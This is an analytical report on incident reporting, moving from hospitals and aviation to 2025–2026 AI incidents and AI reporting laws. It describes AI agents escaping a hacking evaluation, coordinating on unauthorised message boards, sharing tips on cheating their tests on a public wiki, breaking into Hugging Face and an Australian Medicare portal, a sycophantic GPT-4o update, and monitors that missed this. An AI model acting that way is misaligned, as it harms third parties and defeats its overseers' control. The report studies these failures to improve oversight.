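Health services in many countries copied incident reporting from aviation. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of the results. It found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change particular procedures or equipment, but little evidence that patients' outcomes improved or that the organisations became better at learning. Many of the studies had no comparison group, so it remains uncertain how much the systems helped.

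*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2016) argues that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. In aviation, a report is supposed to start an inquiry by people with the time and expertise to find out what happened. A hospital that files thousands of reports about falls and late medicines but investigates few of them learns little that its nurses didn't already know.

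The reports are not even a reliable count of harmful events. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not realise that they should report an event. A ward may therefore have many reports because it is dangerous or just because its nurses are attentive.

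Macrae advises collecting fewer reports and investigating more of them. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing hospitals given more investigators with hospitals given more reporting forms. Aviation does not always follow up its reports either, as the collision over Washington showed.

### What the successful schemes had in common

The best-supported condition for success is that somebody has to use the information at a particular moment. Buchmueller and Carey compared databases of the same kind with and without a duty to check them, and found that only the duty made a difference. In Cardiff, no law made the police read the hospital's data, but they met regularly with people who expected them to act on it. Automated Indicator Sharing and the FAA's database had no comparable duty or expectation.

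The recipient also needs a response that is proportionate to the evidence, and part of an analyst's job is to find a small one. Cardiff's police could move a patrol based on a few weeks' data, and a doctor can refuse one prescription, without being certain. Redesigning the airspace around a capital city is a much bigger decision, although closing a short stretch of route turned out to be a small one.

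It also helps if the information arrives in a form that fits the decision. Cardiff's data gave the street, hour and weapon, and a prescription record concerns the patient in the room. Someone has to sort through millions of internet addresses or thousands of close approaches before they can be used, and adding more makes the sorting harder. The evidence for this condition is weaker than the evidence for a duty to look, because it comes only from comparing schemes that differ in many other ways.

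If a scheme meets all of these conditions, its recipients will probably behave differently, but the harm may still shift elsewhere. Doctor shoppers crossed state lines, and some opioid users may have moved to deadlier drugs. A scheme that counts only what its own recipients see can look successful while the harm continues somewhere else. Cardiff's evaluators could be fairly confident that violence had fallen because they counted injured people, wherever the fights happened.

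## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: who knew what, and when

AI developers log what their systems do and what users type, so they often have evidence of a danger when nobody else does. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, a developer had such evidence for weeks or months before the people affected heard about the danger. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has published long accounts of some of its failures, and governments have released some of its emails, so the number of documented cases doesn't show that it is more careless than its competitors.

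### The shootings at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

Eight months earlier, over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged her account and human reviewers examined it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the posts and some urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. Its threshold for telling police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others",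 and managers decided the case did not meet it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI flags, reviews and bans the account |
| 10 February 2026 | The shootings; OpenAI contacts the police afterwards |
| 24 February | Canadian ministers meet OpenAI |
| 26 February | OpenAI sends the ministers a list of commitments |
| April | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologises to the town |
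| June | British Columbia's privacy commissioner opens an investigation |
| September | The commissioner orders OpenAI to produce documents |
| October | The commissioner's office says OpenAI is challenging the order in court |

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police the town, had information of their own. Dwayne McDonald, the force's commander in British Columbia, said after the shootings that officers had visited the home several times over concerns about the shooter's mental health. They had also seized guns there about two years before the attack, but the lawful owner later got them back. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes warrant applications that also mention mental health problems and a fascination with firearms, but police wrote those applications after the attack.

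This case resembles the hidden-profile experiments, in which each member of a group holds facts that are more informative when combined. OpenAI knew what she had written in her chats but had no access to police records about the guns. The police knew about the guns and her mental health but not about the chats.

OpenAI could have contacted the RCMP in June 2025, as it did after the attack, but it is less clear how officers would have responded. A report that someone had described gun violence to a chatbot might not have alarmed them by itself, but an officer who looked up the address would have found the earlier visits and the seizure. Officers would also have had eight months to talk to the family and find out whether there were guns in the house. But the police had already been worried enough to take guns away, and those guns had been returned. A referral would have given the police a real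 chance to prevent the killings, but the evidence doesn't show that they would probably have succeeded.

For the police, this was an information gap. It arose because OpenAI's managers followed a rule that did not suit the danger. The rule required a threat to be imminent, and an attack eight months away is not, so they may have applied it correctly. Imminence is a sensible condition for sending armed officers to someone's door, but requiring it before warning the police holds back reports of more distant threats, which they have more time to investigate.

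### How high the threshold should be

There are good reasons for a high threshold. People describe violence to chatbots because they are writing novels, playing games or trying to talk about frightening thoughts. Police attention could harm them, and people who expect a chatbot to report them may stop asking it for help.

False alarms would also be common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human reviewers see 20,000 accounts a year with alarming descriptions of violence, and that ten of those users will later attack someone. If OpenAI referred every account, police would receive 2,000 tips for each real attacker. Suppose also that the reviewers disagree about 200 of the accounts, as they did about this one, and that those 200 include five of the ten attackers. If OpenAI referred only those 200, one tip in 40 would concern a real attacker. That chance is far too low to justify an arrest,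 but it could justify checking a name against police files.

A company could therefore refer doubtful cases for a limited check and keep the stricter test for emergencies. The police would have to agree to treat the two kinds of referral differently, since otherwise even a cautious tip could send armed officers to someone's home. The company would also need to limit the number of doubtful referrals. Like the banks in Takáts's model, a developer that faces large damages for failing to report and no consequences for a false alarm has a reason to report almost everything.

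OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that the criteria now account for users who do not mention the target, means or timing of planned violence. She said OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She wrote this 16 days after the shootings, when the outcome was known, so her statement is weak evidence of how staff would treat a similar account before an attack.

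The letter dates some of the changes to "several months ago", which suggests they began before the shootings. If so, rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria might have brought this one to the police in time.

OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. These could speed up future referrals, but they would not have helped in June 2025, because managers had decided against a referral. The company also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

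Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Several victims and families have sued the company, and the provincial government is pursuing its own legal options.

In February, the privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI for information, including about its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. According to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the company did not comply, which led to the investigation and the order. The investigation concerns the use of personal information and whether ChatGPT's responses could influence behaviour, so it may not determine whether OpenAI should have called the police. But the chats are the best evidence of how an officer would have reacted to a tip, and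 most outsiders cannot judge that without seeing them.

### Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack

At Tumbler Ridge, a company and a police force each had only part of the relevant information. In the summer of 2026, what was known was split among different groups of staff within OpenAI.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that act on a computer to carry out tasks, and many were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, they set up a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

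| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff, who trace it to the message board and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Leaders of the response, who do not know about the message board |
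| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Staff know of the attack but not its source |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | Security staff |
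| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, then tells Hugging Face and the public | The company as a whole |

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Other staff had relevant information that had not reached them. One team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days before the response.

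Telling those leaders might not have been enough. The on-call staff knew about the message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. Their decision, an interpretation failure, is the best evidence of how colleagues might have responded to the same fact.

The leaders would have had more evidence, however, because they could have considered the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage together. In the earlier example of scattered warnings, each odd event was four times as likely with a real hazard as without one, so three independent events would raise the probability of a hazard from 1% to 39%. The signs at OpenAI were not independent, since they came from related activity by the same agents, so the increase would have been smaller. But even a much smaller increase could have justified delaying an internal test by a few days.

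### What the wiki could have added

OpenAI may have had another warning. During ordinary web-search tasks, some of its agents had been posting on DseWiki, a mostly inactive German website that anyone could edit. They used it to share answers and tips on cheating in their tests. Outside researchers later found about 18,000 posts by such agents.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, dates the first successful post to 24 May and the busiest period to 16–22 June, when the agents were also fighting the site's administrator over edits. Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on 21 and 22 June, and the activity then died out, which strongly suggests that someone at the company had noticed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, adds that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI did not say in its public statement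 when it found out.

If some staff did know in June, their information could have changed the response on 5 July. The security team treated the trouble as a weakness in one internal service, repaired it and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages. The wiki was evidence that agents were doing the same thing on a different system, during harmless tasks. It suggested that the problem was how the models behaved, in which case repairing one service would not solve it.

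Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki posts, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. The break-in came 19 days after the wiki activity ended, which left time to respond. But Hugging Face could not have fixed flaws that nobody had found yet. Public criticism might have made OpenAI pause its tests. It did later pause some training, but that was after a much more serious event. Telling the people in charge of the July response would have been a more direct way to prevent the attack, and it would not have required a public announcement.

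### Monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had monitors that could have supplied the missing warning. They look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company used them on many training runs but not on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

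That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Investigators who know what happened can easily build an alarm that would have detected it. Even so, the agents' written reasoning included remarks about attacking another company without permission, so an older monitor might have caught some of the attack.

An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June, when the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should help when a warning is ambiguous, because uncertainty is now a reason to pause. Frequent false alarms could still weaken the rule, because each one would interrupt work and tempt staff to dismiss the next alert quickly.

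### The attack OpenAI did not recognise as its own

Hugging Face learned of the break-in before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said that Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it by the time OpenAI noticed. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

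This delay passes the counterfactual test more clearly than the earlier warnings do. From 13 to 19 July, the agents were also working their way into OpenAI's own network. They eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, the day it received the alert. If it had checked its own logs when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it would probably have stopped the agents up to three days earlier and might have protected that cluster.

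Unlike most companies reading about an attack on a supplier, OpenAI had reason to suspect itself, because it was running hacking tests and some of its staff knew that agents had reached the internet.

### The August report

On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own investigation the same day, which OpenAI had asked them to limit to events between 7 and 13 July. Neither OpenAI's report nor its reply to a congressional letter on 31 August mentioned the wiki, although Mowshowitz argues that one of the letter's questions plainly covered it. Reuters and the outside researchers made the story public on 4 September.

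OpenAI replied that the wiki incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. Nolan reported that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when.

Disclosing the wiki incident in August would have been too late to prevent the July attack, but it could have changed what other developers learned from the attack. A reader of the August report could conclude that agents become dangerous when a company asks them to hack and relaxes its safeguards, which might have reassured a developer that ran no hacking tests. But the agents on the wiki had been doing web searches, so such a developer also had a reason to check its logs, though nobody knows how many would have done so.

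Other companies disclosed incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had said their models hacked real systems during testing. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI searched its own records and found a break-in at an Australian government website that it had missed.

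### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a Services Australia portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data.

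Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament allow an unusually precise timeline. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Officials usually date the break-in to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States when it happened.

| Event | Date and time | Time since previous event |
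|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5am | |
| OpenAI's security team has an internal record of it | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42am | 29 days |
| Services Australia's staff first see the email | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35.5 hours |
| Staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber and AI safety officials have all heard | About 19 September | 4 days |
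| Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 3 days |
| The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 24 September | 2 days |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia. For the first 54 days it apparently did not know what its agent had done, but it then knew for at least 29 days before giving notice. Australia took another nine days to inform its senior offices. OpenAI accounted for about 90% of the full 92-day delay, and for about three-quarters of the 38 days when someone had a record of the breach or an email about it.

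These figures measure delay, but not how much harm it caused. The harm depends on what each possible recipient would have done if informed earlier.

#### Services Australia's security staff

This was an information gap, because the staff who could repair the portal responded fairly well once they understood the email. They were already strengthening its security on 14 September, a day before they confirmed the vulnerability. The government later closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the staff would probably have removed the weakness about four weeks sooner.

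Closing the weakness earlier would have prevented little of the known harm, because the agent had already taken the data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", and the government said no personal information was involved, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The remaining danger was that someone else might find the weakness before it was closed. The chance may have been small, but OpenAI was poorly placed to judge it, because Services Australia knew much more about what else an intruder might reach.

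#### Senior officials

Services Australia could repair its own portal, but a warning to senior officials could have led national cyber officials to ask every agency to look for similar activity. OpenAI's model had reached four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. So far there is no public evidence that the nine-day delay allowed further damage, but officials could not have known that in advance.

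The government could also have learned more with a phone call, as Valencia's emergency centre could have. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 12 days later. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September.

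#### OpenAI's own staff

Earlier knowledge would probably have helped most inside OpenAI. The agent entered the portal 23 days before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. A break-in at a government website was more alarming than messages on an internal system, so staff who saw it in June might have stopped similar tests or added monitoring. Staff let the hacking evaluation continue on 27 June, which is a reason to doubt that they would have acted, but they did not know then that an agent had already broken into a government's computers.

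Evidence of the breach was in OpenAI's records from June, much as the close calls near Washington's airport were in the aviation regulator's database, but the company could have detected it only by looking. Its later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) put the cost of reviewing data about its agents' attacks at more than US$500,000 a day. Checking agents while they run could have revealed the breach sooner. Australian security agencies did not notice it either, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why.

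### Why the email travelled slowly

OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability" and gave reassurances about patient records. It also said that an OpenAI model had found and used the weakness, but a busy reader could easily mistake it for a routine tip about a software flaw.

The agency's first steps suggest that staff treated the email as fairly routine. They saw it on a Friday afternoon and started validating it on Monday, even though the agency has a cybersecurity centre that operates around the clock. The email included the location of the weakness, which the technical staff needed. But senior officials needed to know that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to, and the routine process had no quick way to get that information to them.

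According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had waited so that it could finish investigating and explain the breach in full, and it accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Waiting did not achieve its purpose, because the email was only five paragraphs long and the government still needed a briefing to understand what had happened. A two-stage notice would have worked better. OpenAI could have told Australia about the portal and the weakness by mid-August, so that Australia could repair it, and sent a fuller explanation later. An early notice is more likely to contain mistakes, but Australia could have checked the main claim itself.

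According to Bot Mutiny, Marles also met Altman in early September, while Marles was acting prime minister, and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it at the time. If he didn't, OpenAI had still not told its own chief executive several weeks after recording the breach.

Albanese criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI notified the government. The company apologised on 29 September (*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, The Queenslander, 2026). The case supports faster notification, but a deadline for developers would have addressed only part of the problem. If OpenAI had sent the same email to the same inbox on 12 August, senior officials might still not have heard about it until 21 August.

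### A release that testers had doubts about

In an incident that involved no outside recipient, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

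In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

The people deciding on the release knew about the testers' concerns, so better reporting would not have helped. This was mainly an interpretation failure, because managers trusted the measurements they had over a vague concern about something they had not measured. The concern was too weak to justify cancelling the update, but it could have justified delaying it a few days to find out what the testers had noticed.

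Managers made a similar choice about the Tumbler Ridge account two months later. In both cases, some employees were worried, and the company's formal criteria gave their worry too little weight. Requiring a further check when reviewers seriously disagree would take such worries into account without letting any one employee block a release or send police to someone's home.

### The cases by broken link

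| Case | Main broken link | Other breaks | Would earlier information have changed the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update, April 2025 | Interpret | Detect: no specific test | Probably not, unless the testers' concerns had been more specific |
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 to February 2026 | Pass on, because of OpenAI's threshold | Detect the second account; possibly act, given the earlier police visits | Possibly, if police had combined the tip with their own records |
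| Hugging Face, before the attack | Interpret, by the on-call staff | Pass on between OpenAI's teams; detect, because monitors were not running | Possibly, if one person had seen all the signs |
| Hugging Face, after the attack | Detect | Pass on what staff knew about agents reaching the internet | Yes, by stopping the agents up to three days sooner |
| Wiki posts left out of the August report | Pass on | None known | Not for the July attack; possibly for other developers |
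| Medicare portal, before the email | Detect, then pass on | None known | Yes for the repair; possibly for OpenAI's later tests |
| Medicare portal, after the email | Pass on to senior officials | Interpret; ask OpenAI for details | Yes for the timing of the response; no known further harm |

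## Reporting rules for AI incidents

US federal law does not generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that existing duties depend on what else the incident causes. A public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour has no such consequence. The rules written specifically for AI incidents come from the European Union and a few US states.

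### What developers must report

California's law is *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), or SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California's but give developers less time to report incidents.

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for reports under Article 55.

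| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable police or safety agency if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |
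| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk systems | Authorities in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

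SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
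3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. None of them would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because a user describing violence to a chatbot is not a malfunction of the model. The 24-hour rule would not have helped either, since it applies only to critical safety incidents.

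California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, the deadline would have run from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August. A 15-day limit would have required notice by 27 August, and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. The actual notice came on 10 September. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had that record.

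*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar delay at Anthropic. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about it. A deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten this kind of delay, and it gives developers a small reason not to look for incidents.

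### What happens to a report

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, must review each report from a developer. It may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined information. The law does not let the office order a company to stop a test.

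If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to California 15 days after connecting its agents to the break-in, the report would have arrived in early August, after OpenAI had stopped the tests and told the public. The report could still have helped other developers, but the annual summary is a slow way to reach them. An incident reported in February 2027 might not appear until January 2028, and then only as part of a total.

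The report may also contain too little information. California's form has to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may send an amended report but doesn't have to.

The EU requires more of the bodies that receive incident reports. Under Article 73, national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification. The developer must investigate, and it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. Article 55 sets no such deadline for the AI Office, but the Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

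### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident in the law, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

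It is less clear whether this incident is of the fourth kind. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking. Leaving messages for one another on an unauthorised board was certainly evasion, but whether it was also deception depends on what the agents did to hide it. Officials would also have to decide that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about both points, which is a weakness in a rule that companies have to apply to themselves.

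New York and Illinois would probably reach the same answer as California. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
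- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta say that this arguably leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

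The best argument for a duty to report is probably that the incident seriously harmed property, since the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. That argument largely depends on whether a compromised server counts as damaged property if nobody has to replace it. The code of practice is clearer, because its signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, but breaking that promise is not automatically a breach of the Act. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about which description fits an internal test that escaped onto the internet.

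OpenAI notified the AI Office, which, according to Fischer and Presta, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is some evidence that recipients of incident reports will use legal powers if they have them, and the investigation could reveal facts that OpenAI's report omitted. But it began because OpenAI sent a notification that the law may not have required. Until the Commission or a court settles whether such notifications are required, another developer could decide not to report a similar attack and argue that the law allowed this.

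### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), NSA and CISA published a much broader definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document contains ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test advanced AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.

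In the guidance, a *control incident* occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. Actions directed by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, don't count as uninstructed. A *control near miss* is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

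A near miss under the guidance is further from harm than a near miss in other fields. In aviation, a near miss is when two aircraft almost collide. The guidance treats an agent's escape from its test as a full incident even if the agent happens to do no damage, so a near miss would be an agent that almost escaped.

The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach are control incidents under this definition. It would probably also cover OpenAI's agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, and their posts on the German wiki. Hoefer gives a milder example, in which a model that Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a US visa form, found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The definition leaves out Tumbler Ridge, where a person misused a chatbot, and the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which involved no agent.

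According to Hoefer, the guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report afterwards. They should then strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Such records would have been useful on 5 July, when the leaders of OpenAI's security response did not know what colleagues had found in May and June.

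NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to score the severity of incidents and near misses, rehearse their response, and write a policy setting out what they will do in defined situations. A policy of stopping any test in which agents communicate without permission would have applied on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff found the message board and let the evaluation continue. Stopping the test would have suited the danger, unlike the fixed response at Three Mile Island, because pausing an internal test does little harm.

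Developers are some way from following all of the guidance. It warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress the same month that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

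### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants lawmakers to change the reporting rules in US states and the EU. The table shows which type of breakdown each recommendation mainly addresses.

| Recommendation | Main breakdown | Where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Information gap | Early signs of trouble that harmed nobody |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Information gap | The agent that broke into the Medicare portal during an internal task |
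| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Interpretation failure | The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Information gap | The days when OpenAI knew of the attack but not that its own agents were responsible |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Information gap | Any investigation that starts months later |
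| Try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to those who report | Information gap | Warnings that staff or lawyers are afraid to put in writing |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Failure to act, though sharing lessons closes an information gap | The second message board, which agents set up after OpenAI had repaired one service |

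Five of the seven recommendations are about getting or keeping information. They suit the Medicare breach, where OpenAI had no record of the break-in for weeks and then told nobody outside the company. They suit the run-up to the Hugging Face attack less well, because the on-call staff had the most important fact and misjudged it. The other two recommendations, on investigation and follow-up, therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests.

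### Near misses: signal or noise

Many people who study incident reporting want it to include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, counts them as incidents in its working definition. The case for including them is strong in AI because when an agent leaves its test environment and does no damage, luck may be the only reason.

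Reporting rules could produce more reports than regulators can act on. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think AI systems may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times in the summer of 2026. The aviation regulator had thousands of close approaches on record and still did not prevent the collision over Washington.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers send an agency 1,000 near-miss reports a year and it can investigate 100 properly. Three describe events that will lead to a serious attack. If the agency picks reports at random, it has a 27% chance of investigating at least one of the three (1 − 0.9³). If developers send twice as many reports and the extra ones are all harmless, the chance falls to 14%. But if the three are among the 200 reports with the highest severity scores, and the agency picks its 100 at random from those,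 the chance rises to 88%.

Without near-miss reporting, the chance would be zero. A large, disorganized set of reports is therefore better than none, unless reading it takes investigators away from something more serious. Sorting the reports well matters much more than collecting more of them.

A workable rule might require developers to promptly report any event in which an agent got past a control, and let them report the rest as totals for each type of event. Developers with revenue above $500 million already send California a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the totals could go in the same document. The prompt reports should also explain what prevented harm, so that readers are not reassured when it was only luck.

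Excessive fines could encourage companies to report everything, as in Takáts's model of banks, but California's seem too small for that. The maximum is $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella), which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. A developer is more likely to stay silent to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

### Safe harbours: candour against accountability

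A useful report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. A report that staff had seen agents break the rules in May and let tests continue in June would be good evidence for that argument.

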